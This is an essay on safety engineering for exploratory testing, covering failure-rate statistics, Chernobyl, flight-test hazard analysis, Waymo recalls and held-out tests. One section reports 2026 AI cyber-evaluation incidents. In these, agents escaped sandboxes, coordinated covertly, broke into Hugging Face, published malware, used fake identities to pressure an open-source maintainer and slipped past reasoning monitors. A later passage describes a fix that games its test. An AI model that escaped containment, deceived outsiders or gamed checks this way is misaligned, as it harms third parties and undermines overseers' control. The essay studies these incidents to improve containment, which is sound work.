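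Both columns assume that the fix leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is cautious if the fix works, since it gives no credit for removing the fault, but not if the fix introduces a worse fault, which Littlewood and Wright say they found no easy way to model. The risk of a worse fault is considerable with emergent failures, because a new rule for one robot changes the situations all the others encounter. For example, queues formed at the lift after the hospital's engineers added permissions for the fire door.

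Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless someone can justify keeping the old data. This rule is hard to follow for products that change often. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that automated cars may get software updates every week, and that each update may invalidate earlier experience. A fleet that had to drive 275 million miles between weekly updates would need about 65,000 cars running day and night. In practice, developers must argue that most of an update does not affect safety, and they base that argument on analysis of the change rather than on mileage.

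### Estimating the chance of a new failure type

The rule of three puts a ceiling on failures when testers have seen none. More often, testers have a pile of failures and want to know how many kinds are still missing. The *Good–Turing estimate* uses the kinds that have turned up exactly once. If f₁ is their number and n is the number of runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is approximately

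f₁ / n

To see why, we can set aside one run and treat it as the next one. Its failure type is new only if no other run showed it. Repeating this for each of the n runs gives a new type f₁ times, where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next run shows a new type is f₁/n. With 1,000 independent runs and 12 such types, this is about 1.2 per cent. Runs without a failure, and runs whose failure type was seen more than once, count only towards n.

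The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The runs are independent, so one failure doesn't make a similar one more likely in the next run.
- The next run comes from the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones.
- The testers have not changed the system in the meantime.
- They group the failures correctly. If they count a jam at each of twelve doors as a separate type, they get twelve types seen once, whereas one type seen twelve times would give an estimate of zero.

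A search algorithm's results violate the first assumption because the algorithm keeps returning to variants of what it has already found. A test programme that raises severity in steps violates the second assumption. Engineers who want a Good–Turing estimate need to set aside a batch of random runs for it.

Even then, the estimate does not measure the severity of harm or the number of missing types. An estimate of 1.2 per cent could come from 24 types with a chance of 1 in 2,000 each or from 1,200 types with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each. Types can still be missing when the estimate is zero, because a type that occurs in 1 run in 5,000 has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs.

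*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, April 2026) extends the idea from failures to situations in which a machine learning system has too little data. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all situations that appear fewer than a chosen number of times in the data. If that number is one, it is the total probability of situations that never appear, which Good–Turing estimates.

Pal and colleagues used recordings from wearable motion sensors and a public sample of 275 hospital admissions. They defined a "situation" in the admissions data as the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, and in the sensor data as an activity, such as walking, combined with the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. At a threshold of five, the blind-spot mass was 0.949 in both datasets. They take this agreement as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine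 learning in use.

The calculation does not support so broad a conclusion. The paper presents a Good–Turing method, but Pal and colleagues computed these figures from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any situation that never appeared. The hospital's figure of 0.949 therefore describes only the data they had. It means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times, which is unsurprising with so many codes and so few patients.

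The figure also depends on how finely the researchers divide the situations. In a second set of sensor data, 1,533 recordings fell into 14 situations by activity alone, and into 78 once tilt and intensity were included. The blind-spot mass rose although the data had not changed. Coarser codes would lower the hospital figure, so the match at 0.949 may well be a coincidence. The method is more useful for showing engineers which situations have little data and what to collect next, though it doesn't show that the system fails in those situations.

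### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that repeatedly driving an automated car and fixing its failures may never make it safe enough if surprises on the road have a *heavy tail*, meaning that there are very many kinds and each is very rare. It therefore questions whether automated cars fit the usual test-first assumption that finding and fixing hazards makes a system steadily safer.

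Two hypothetical systems show the difference. Each fails once in 1,000 hours on average. In the first, ten hazards cause all the failures, and in the second, 100,000 do. Testers run each system for 50,000 hours and then successfully fix every hazard they have seen.

| | Ten hazards | 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each hazard | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 100 million hours |
| Failures expected during the test | 50 | 50 |
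| Different hazards found | Usually all 10 | About 50 |
| Failure rate after the fixes | About once in 150,000 hours | About once in 1,000 hours |

The second team has fixed five times as many hazards and lowered the failure rate by 0.05 per cent. It would need about 69 million hours of testing to halve the rate.

Halfway through, after 50,000 hours, both programmes have recorded about 50 failures. They differ in their Good–Turing estimates, which depend on how many hazards have been seen exactly once. The first team has seen most hazards about five times and almost none only once, so little is left to find. The second team has seen about 50 hazards once each, so it can expect about one new hazard per 1,000 hours, which is the failure rate the system started with.

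*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer who collects 100 million miles of road data, uses it to simulate 10 billion miles, and drives 10 million more as a check. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the road data and a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the check. The simulated miles don't make up for events missing from the road data, because they are based on that data. If there are many such events, the car will encounter one of them far more often than once in 100 million miles.

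Only data can show whether real roads are like the second system, and Koopman offers more argument than data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* he notes that ordinary things combine in endless ways. A car's training data will include signs, poles and people, but the car must still treat a stop sign held by a construction worker differently from one on a post. He also reports that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and concluded that they can't catch every case. This makes a heavy tail plausible, but a developer could provide much better evidence by publishing how many failure types it has seen once, twice and so on.

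The argument is also weaker where one fix removes many hazards. If the 100,000 hazards came from only 20 mechanisms, 5,000 each, 50 failures would probably reveal about 18 mechanisms, and fixing those would remove around 90 per cent of the risk. Whether such fixes are possible depends on the system. A permission rule for robots covers every doorway at once, but retraining a neural network on one kind of mistake may not even correct that mistake. Koopman cites a news report from March 2026 about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

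Another response is to let the system request help in situations nobody foresaw. Robotaxi companies already do this with remote assistants, who advise a car when its software is uncertain. This works only if the software can detect its own uncertainty, and Koopman warns that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The fallback can also fail in an emergent way. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars may correctly request help within a few minutes, then wait in the road because too few assistants are available.

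## Hazards created by the tests themselves

More testing can reduce some of this uncertainty, but a test can also cause the loss it is meant to prevent. Testers often switch off protections that would hide the behaviour they want to see and push conditions beyond normal use. In a test-first programme, they also run the test without knowing what will happen. A good record in normal operation therefore doesn't show that an exploratory test is safe.

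### The Chernobyl turbine test

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of a safety feature. If the plant lost its outside electricity, the pumps that cooled the reactor would have no power until the diesel generators started. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could drive some of the pumps in the meantime.

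The plan called for the reactor to produce 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, out of a maximum of 3,200. The grid controller in Kyiv needed the electricity, which delayed the test by several hours, into the night shift. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the power fell to about 30 megawatts. The operators could raise it only to about 200, but they went ahead with the test. By then they had withdrawn more control rods than the rules allowed. They had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine lost its steam. According to the Soviet government's 1986 report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they blocked it so that they could repeat the test if the first attempt failed.

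This type of reactor was unstable at low power because extra steam in the core raised the power, which produced more steam. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds after the test began. As the control rods entered the core, their graphite sections pushed water from the bottom, which at first increased the power. The reactor exploded within seconds, and about 30 workers and firefighters died within months.

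The Soviet report described the safety section of the test plan as a formality. Staff had to get the shift foreman's permission for switching operations and follow the usual instructions in an emergency, but the plan contained almost no extra precautions. The plant treated the run-down as an electrical test, and the person in charge was an electrical engineer, not a reactor specialist. Reactor specialists reviewing the plan could have set a minimum power below which the crew had to abandon the test. As at Wolsong, low power was the harder condition, though it may have seemed more cautious.

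In INSAG-7, a 1992 report, the IAEA's safety advisory group put more of the blame on the reactor's design and on the designers' failure to warn the operators. It also concluded that disconnecting the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required, had not contributed to the accident. So a test that switches off a protection may be dangerous for other reasons.

### AI evaluations that reached outside systems

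AI developers run cybersecurity evaluations to find out how well a model can break into computers. They give agents a target in a sandbox and usually turn off the filters that customers' versions have, to measure what the underlying model can do. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents in such tests had attacked real systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July evaluation of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they got past the controls, exchanged messages on an improvised board and looked for answers on other companies' systems. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among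 the 198 that no model had solved.

Most of the agents already had the right answer by then. They had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, and in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include that check.

OpenAI had not used its customer safeguards or the monitors that read a model's written reasoning in this evaluation. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident.

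OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the evaluations. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. After an outage in early July, the security team accidentally erased the board while making repairs, but the leaders of that response did not know how significant the board was, and the evaluations resumed. The agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore can't establish what went wrong in May and June.

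OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its research systems. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

Anthropic began checking its own evaluations two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left access open. In one run, the model published malicious software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour.

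The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for roughly three months, as the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed and which it found only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

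Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now verify that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation and check that the task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no internet.

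The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access open. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

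Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined, but by the rule of three this excludes only rates above about 7 per cent, even if all five behave alike.

AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The evaluation had no monitoring of its own, so AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and testers have to justify internet access each time.

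Tasks that were impossible, or seemed so, contributed to the incidents at all three organisations. Some of AISI's prompts contained errors that led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and some of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets. An impossible task makes a test more severe without anyone having decided that it should be. But impossible tasks don't fully explain the incidents, since some of AISI's agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

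### How testers analyse the hazards of a test

In flight testing, a *test hazard analysis* lists a manoeuvre's hazards, the precautions against them, and what the crew will do if something goes wrong anyway. The hazards of the test can differ from those of the product. For example, a passenger jet in service will rarely fly close to its stalling speed with one engine shut down, but a test crew may do so several times in a morning.

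Testers usually find these hazards by bringing experienced people together or by revising the plan from a similar programme. Both methods work less well for a new design. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in New Mexico during a take-off test with one engine throttled back, killing all four people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Gulfstream had overestimated the angle to the airflow at which the wing would stall near the ground. The aircraft had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier flights, but the company did not investigate those events adequately and, as at OpenAI, the programme continued before anyone had properly explained the warning. The Board also listed the failure to identify potential hazards fully as a contributing factor.

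Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, offers a more systematic method, which extends STPA to the organisation that runs the test. He applies it to a US Air Force product test. Montes distinguishes hazards of the testing process from hazards of the product's design and use. He argues that testers should analyse both, because a test is the first time a design is put into real operation.

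His approach suits the OpenAI case well. A drawing of that test would show the evaluation team's commands as "start", "stop" and "resume". It would be unsafe for the team to give "resume" before anyone understands why the last run went wrong, or to withhold "stop" while agents are outside their sandbox. The drawing would also need a feedback arrow from the team that noticed the message board in May to the people who decided in July to carry on. An analyst could have noticed that this arrow was missing without knowing how the agents would escape.

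### The minimum analysis before an exploratory test

A test-first team can't be expected to list every way a test might go wrong. But it can list what the system could reach and damage, and decide how to limit that. For a night test with sixteen delivery robots in an empty wing of the hospital, the minimum might look like this:

| Question | Answer for the hospital |
|---|---|
| What is the credible worst outcome? | Robots leave the wing and block an exit from an occupied ward during a real fire |
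| What contains the system? | A low steel barrier that people can step over and robots can't cross |
| Who or what watches the test live? | An observer in the wing, and an alarm for any robot at the barrier |
| When must the test end? | A robot crosses the barrier, the observer loses the camera picture, or the fire alarm sounds |
| Who can stop it? | The night test lead, by name, with a deputy |

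The team should choose the credible worst outcome by asking what the system could do with its access, even if nobody expects it to. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but the same access let them contact strangers.

Containment has to work even if the system behaves badly, so the hospital can't rely on telling its robots' software to stay in the wing, because that software is what it is testing. Good behaviour in one run doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the next. One of Anthropic's research models stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was real, which the company first reported as a hopeful sign. When researchers later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Telling a system that its target is real can be just as unreliable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real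 GitHub project in test* that, in AISI's follow-up work, Mythos 5 often continued after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

The team should also test the barrier before relying on it, and have a second one. Anthropic's sandbox was open because nobody had checked it. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but it still had unknown flaws.

Live monitoring has to be quick enough to prevent harm. Anthropic's malicious package was online for about an hour. Under OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the 15 systems that ran the package had done so at a steady rate over the hour, seven or eight would have run it before such a deadline. Automatic blocking is safer for actions that take seconds.

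Monitors need to check a model's actions as well as its explanations. Anthropic found that its new monitors for written reasoning would have missed the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as a simulation.

Testers should agree on the abort criteria before the test, when nobody is tired or close to a result. They also have to check that stopping is safe in every state the test might reach. At Chernobyl, the shutdown button made things worse. A button that freezes all sixteen robots could leave three of them in a fire doorway, so the hospital's button should send them to waiting areas instead. The observer should also be able to push a disabled robot aside by hand.

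The person who can stop the test needs to understand the hazard and be free to act on it, so an engineer whose project is already late is a poor choice. The person with authority to stop the test, or someone equally independent, should also approve any restart, because both OpenAI and Gulfstream carried on after a warning.

### Does containment make a test less realistic?

Containment makes tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a capable attacker would have it. An agent in a sealed sandbox can't download the tools it would normally use, so a low score may reflect the sandbox's limits more than the agent's. The agent may also notice that it is being tested and behave more carefully.

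But removing containment doesn't guarantee that a model will believe its environment is real. Anthropic's models had access to the real internet, yet two of the three that Anthropic studied in depth wrote in their reasoning that it was simulated. Outsiders faced the full danger of a realistic test, while the researchers still had to work out whether the models would have acted the same way if they had known the internet was real.

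Testers can often keep the kind of realism they need and drop the rest. If they want to know whether an agent can use a downloaded tool, they can allow downloads from an approved list and block all messages to strangers. They can also run a monitor outside the sandbox, which needn't change anything the agent can see until it intervenes. If the monitor stops an attempt to deceive someone, the testers won't learn whether the attempt would have succeeded, but the attempt itself is usually enough to identify the hazard.

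Some findings would still be harder to get from a sealed test. Before July, a team building one might not have thought to include a simulated maintainer for an agent to deceive. Other models have since carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations, according to Kumari, but by then the testers knew what to simulate. The results of such simulations are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replica of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test.

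This uncertainty is a drawback for the testers, but they chose to run the evaluation, while the maintainer who had to fend off fake identities never agreed to take part. If a test needs contact with outsiders, the testers can recruit volunteers and tell them what might happen. They can also add realism in steps, for example by opening one outside service at a time, after a deliberate trial has shown that the monitor detects a breach and the stop command works.

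## From a test finding to a risk control

If three robots get stuck in a fire doorway during a test, the finding makes the hospital safer only once the engineers change the robots, the building or the way staff use the robots. The engineers first reproduce the failure, find which conditions it depends on, explain the cause and enter the hazard in the log. Then they judge how often people would be exposed and how bad the harm could be, choose a control, retest, and record the risk that remains.

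### Finding the conditions that matter

A failed run usually includes more conditions than it takes to cause the failure. Suppose the robots jammed in a run with twelve robots, a lunchtime rush, a closed lift and a wet floor. Once the engineers can reproduce the jam, they remove one condition at a time and rerun the test. If the robots still jam on a dry floor, the wet floor was irrelevant. The engineers stop when removing any remaining condition prevents the jam.

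This procedure can mislead the engineers when two conditions have the same effect. The rush and the closed lift might each be enough to bunch the robots together. If the engineers remove the rush first, the jam still happens, so they discard the rush. Then they reopen the lift, the jam disappears, and they blame the lift. If they had started with the lift, they would have blamed the rush. They can catch this error by restoring each discarded condition at the end, without the ones that seemed to matter, and checking whether the jam returns. Here they would learn that the jam requires only that three robots reach one door within a few seconds, whatever the reason.

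### When there is no part to replace

A mechanic who finds a seized brake knows to repair or replace it. An emergent failure often has no faulty part to replace, so engineers have to change how the parts affect one another, for example by deciding which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a failure much like this in 2025 and reported it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus or another priority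 vehicle. Those cars drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm, the sign that swings out from its side.

Keeping out of a bus's way is sensible, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Although the new prediction method produced a wrong conclusion, Waymo's remedy addressed the conflict between the two rules, so that staying stopped for a school bus now takes priority over getting out of the way. The recall covered all 3,067 cars with the software and listed the part number as "N/A".

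### Exposure, severity and the log entry

The team should open a log entry as soon as it can describe the hazard, even if it is still arguing about the cause. Someone has to decide whether the system can keep running in the meantime.

*Exposure* is how often people would be in a position to be harmed. With twelve robots, an exit was blocked in 3 per cent of simulated shifts, or about 33 times a year. If a porter clears each jam in 20 minutes, an exit is blocked for 11 hours a year, or about one eight-hundredth of the time. If fires start independently of jams, an exit would be blocked in about one fire in 800.

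That assumption is doubtful. A fire alarm may stop the lifts, and in the earlier simulations a lift out of service made blocked exits far more common. The true chance is probably much higher than 1 in 800, and the engineers should simulate the alarm to estimate it. The severity is easier to judge, because a blocked exit in a fire could kill several people. The team should record probability and severity separately, because multiplying them into a single score can mislead, as it can in FMEA.

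### An order of controls

Controls differ in how much they depend on everything else behaving correctly. The table starts with the one that depends on the least.

| Control | Example for the hospital | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the interaction | Robots use a service corridor that is not an exit route | Very little |
| Add an independent guard | Something outside the robots admits one at a time to a doorway | The guard and its signals |
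| Narrow the operating limits | No more than eight robots in a wing | The count of robots |
| Monitor and intervene | A porter watches a screen and moves stuck robots | The screen, the porter and the command |
| Instruct people | A notice asks staff to keep robots away from fire doors | Every member of staff, every time |

A service corridor would be best, but the hospital doesn't have one. The engineers choose two controls from the middle of the table. The fleet server lets only one robot into a doorway at a time, and each wing is limited to eight robots. The server is independent of the robots' stop rule but relies on the radio network, and the testers had already found that late messages could let a second robot into a doorway.

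Monitoring ranks lower because the person who intervenes can be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes such a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

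### Retesting at twelve robots

With the cap in force, no wing should hold twelve robots. The engineers test that number anyway, because the cap could fail. For example, the server might lose its count when it restarts, or a porter might push a robot into the next wing by hand.

The engineers first switch off the cap and put all twelve robots in one wing to test the access rule alone. With both controls on, one could hide a weakness in the other, much as the automatic power cut at Wolsong could hide slow valves. If the robots block no exit in 600 simulated shifts, the rule has clearly helped, because the engineers would have expected about 18 shifts with a blocked exit at the old rate.

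Next they turn both controls on and spread the robots over two wings joined by a fire door. In 5 of 200 shifts, a robot stands in front of that door for hours. The east wing is full, with eight robots, so a robot coming from the west waits at the door for a place. A robot in the east wing tries to leave through the same door, but the access rule requires the floor beyond to be clear, and the waiting robot is standing on it, so neither robot moves.

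The cap and the access rule both work as designed, but together they have blocked an exit again. The engineers move the waiting place five metres back from the door and repeat both tests, and each runs for 600 shifts without a failure. If they had tested each control only on its own, they would have approved both.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo owns its cars and can change their software remotely, so its recalls don't involve a trip to a garage. Three of its 2026 recalls show several rounds of findings, limits and fixes.

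| | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report filed | 6 May | 17 June, amended 2 July | 19 November |
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Incidents listed | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| Interim limit | Fewer fast roads when flooding is likely | Restrictions on freeway driving | No freeway driving |
| Software fix | In development when filed | Installed 16–29 June | In development when filed |

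Waymo learned of all three hazards from what its cars did on public roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the one event that started the flood recall. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car's perception had worked, but the weakness was in its response. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, which may be why the software slowed the car instead.

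Waymo narrowed the operating limits the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It had no final fix to report in May, and NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report.

Limits like these work only if someone can predict which roads will flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, so the April limits were probably too loose or covered too few roads. A ban on freeway driving is much easier to enforce because the weather doesn't change which roads are freeways.

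The freeway recall followed two rounds of incidents. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, so the restrictions had either ended by then or never covered that area. CBS News spoke to a passenger whose car sped up among construction signs in May, with police behind it.

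Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It gave the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. These two causes need different fixes. Failing to recognise the zone is a weakness in one part of the car, its perception, whereas entering a recognised zone to avoid another hazard comes from a conflict between two sensible rules, as it did with the cars at the school buses.

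The June software addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Public rides resumed on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to the news report *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

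### Does November repeat June?

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the November recall documents that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two of these incidents. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. On 6 November a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

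The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November and called them an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News, the DMV noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective action after similar incidents in May. The ban also covers driverless testing, though Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel. To get the ban lifted, the company has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states.

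The November case involves the same hazard as the June case, a driverless car travelling along a closed freeway lane where people may be working. An engineer who had logged the June hazard in those words would have reopened the entry in October instead of starting a new one.

It is much less clear whether the cause is the same. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. The June software may have fixed one cause and left another, or made the original failure rarer without removing it.

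The incident counts cannot settle this without the number of freeway miles driven. There were 13 incidents in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, but Waymo had expanded its fleet and service in between. The rate per mile fell by more than two-thirds if its cars drove three times as many freeway miles in the autumn, but by only about 15% if they drove the same distance.

None of the closed-lane incidents in November's recall caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo's overall record is good. The Phoenix news report cites an insurance industry study in which Waymo's crash rate there was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers, although the researchers warned that such comparisons are difficult. This record is a strong argument against taking the cars off every road, but it is weak evidence about the risk to construction workers, because construction zones make up a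 small part of all driving and a serious hazard there would hardly affect the average.

### Withholding a release

An operating limit can exclude one kind of road, as a freeway ban does, or go as far as holding back a whole product. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (the actions it had permission to take).

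Withholding the model suits a hazard whose triggering conditions are unknown, because it protects the public whatever those conditions are. A narrower limit, such as blocking payments or access to certain websites, works only if the developer can say where the model is likely to overstep.

Withholding a model from release doesn't protect anyone from its use inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an internal evaluation, so an unreleased model still needs containment and monitoring. Customers also lose a useful product and the company loses revenue, so the pressure to release the model will grow. A developer can resist that pressure better if it writes down beforehand what evidence would justify a release. A company can also lift a self-imposed limit on its own, whereas Waymo has to convince the DMV to lift one.

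### Fixes that fit only the test

A fix can pass its test without removing the hazard. The earlier fire door test passed if no robot stood still in the doorway for more than three seconds. Suppose a programmer makes each stuck robot roll a few centimetres back and forth every two seconds. Every run now passes, but nobody can get through the door. Few programmers would do this on purpose, but an algorithm that adjusts the robots' behaviour to improve their test scores could easily produce the same behaviour. A better test oracle would check whether a person could walk through.

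More often, the fix is genuine but too narrow. Waymo's June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The police on Interstate 280 were holding back moving traffic. If they were not in a construction zone, the improvement would not have applied, even though the car needed much the same behaviour.

The school-bus fix may have had a similar limitation. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that by 1 December the company had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin. The school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while pupils were getting on and off buses, a restriction that would have been simple to apply, but according to the district the company refused.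 The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. In January, the car in Austin moved because a person told it that the bus had no active signals, not because its software calculated that it was in the bus's way. Even if the new software worked perfectly, the car would still have passed the bus. Engineers therefore need to check a fix against every way they can think of that the hazard could occur, not just the cause they found first.

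They can also look for the same kind of cause elsewhere. At the school buses and in some of the construction zones, a reasonable rule took priority over another that should have come first. A team that logs this as "wrong priority between two driving rules" has a reason to examine other pairs. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, which an analyst could review in a few weeks, using simulations for the doubtful ones.

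A fix can also create a new interaction, as the cap did at the door between the wings. A car that stopped for every traffic cone would never enter a construction zone, but it might also stop in a fast lane beside a harmless row of cones. The retest must therefore include cases where the fix should do nothing.

### Varied cases and held-out tests

To learn whether a fix works beyond the run that failed, engineers have to test it in varied cases. For the robots, they can change things that shouldn't matter, such as the door or the floor, and things that might, such as message delays and the order of arrival.

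*Held-out tests* are cases that the people writing the fix don't see until they have finished. Suppose the new software passes all 200 cases the programmers worked with, but only 31 of 40 held-out cases. Without the held-out cases, the team would have recorded a perfect score, even though the programmers had probably fitted the fix to the cases they knew.

The team should hold out whole kinds of case, such as every run at a double door. If it instead generates 240 versions of a jam at one door and holds out 40 at random, the held-out cases will be near copies of the others, and almost any fix will pass them. For Waymo after April, lanes closed only by cones would have made a demanding held-out set, because the Phoenix cars had all driven past signs for closed ramps. Cars in the Bay Area encountered cones on real roads a month later.

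Held-out cases can serve as a fresh test only once. After the programmers study the nine failures, they are familiar with those cases, so the next version needs new ones. The old cases are still useful for checking that later updates don't bring a failure back.

Even a good retest leaves out much of what happens in service. Waymo used simulation and testing before its cars returned to freeways, then reopened the service city by city. The first incident in the November recall happened on 1 October, about nine weeks after public rides resumed. If Waymo had looked at its record in late September, it could reasonably have believed the problem was solved.

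### Recording what is left

After the retest, the hospital's engineers update the log entry instead of closing it.

| Field | When the team opens the entry | After the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Robots block an exit route | Unchanged |
| Triggering condition | Several robots reach a fire door together | Also a robot that waits at the door of a full wing |
| Cause | Probably the stop rule | The stop rule; also the cap combined with the access rule |
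| Evidence | Blocked exits in 6 of 200 shifts | None in 600 shifts, in each of two tests |
| Controls | No more than four robots, with a porter present | Access rule, cap of eight per wing, waiting places five metres from doors |
| Residual risk | Not yet estimated | Up to one blocked exit in 67 days, plus causes missing from the simulator |
| Reopen if | A robot blocks an exit | A robot blocks an exit, the software changes, or the fleet exceeds twelve |

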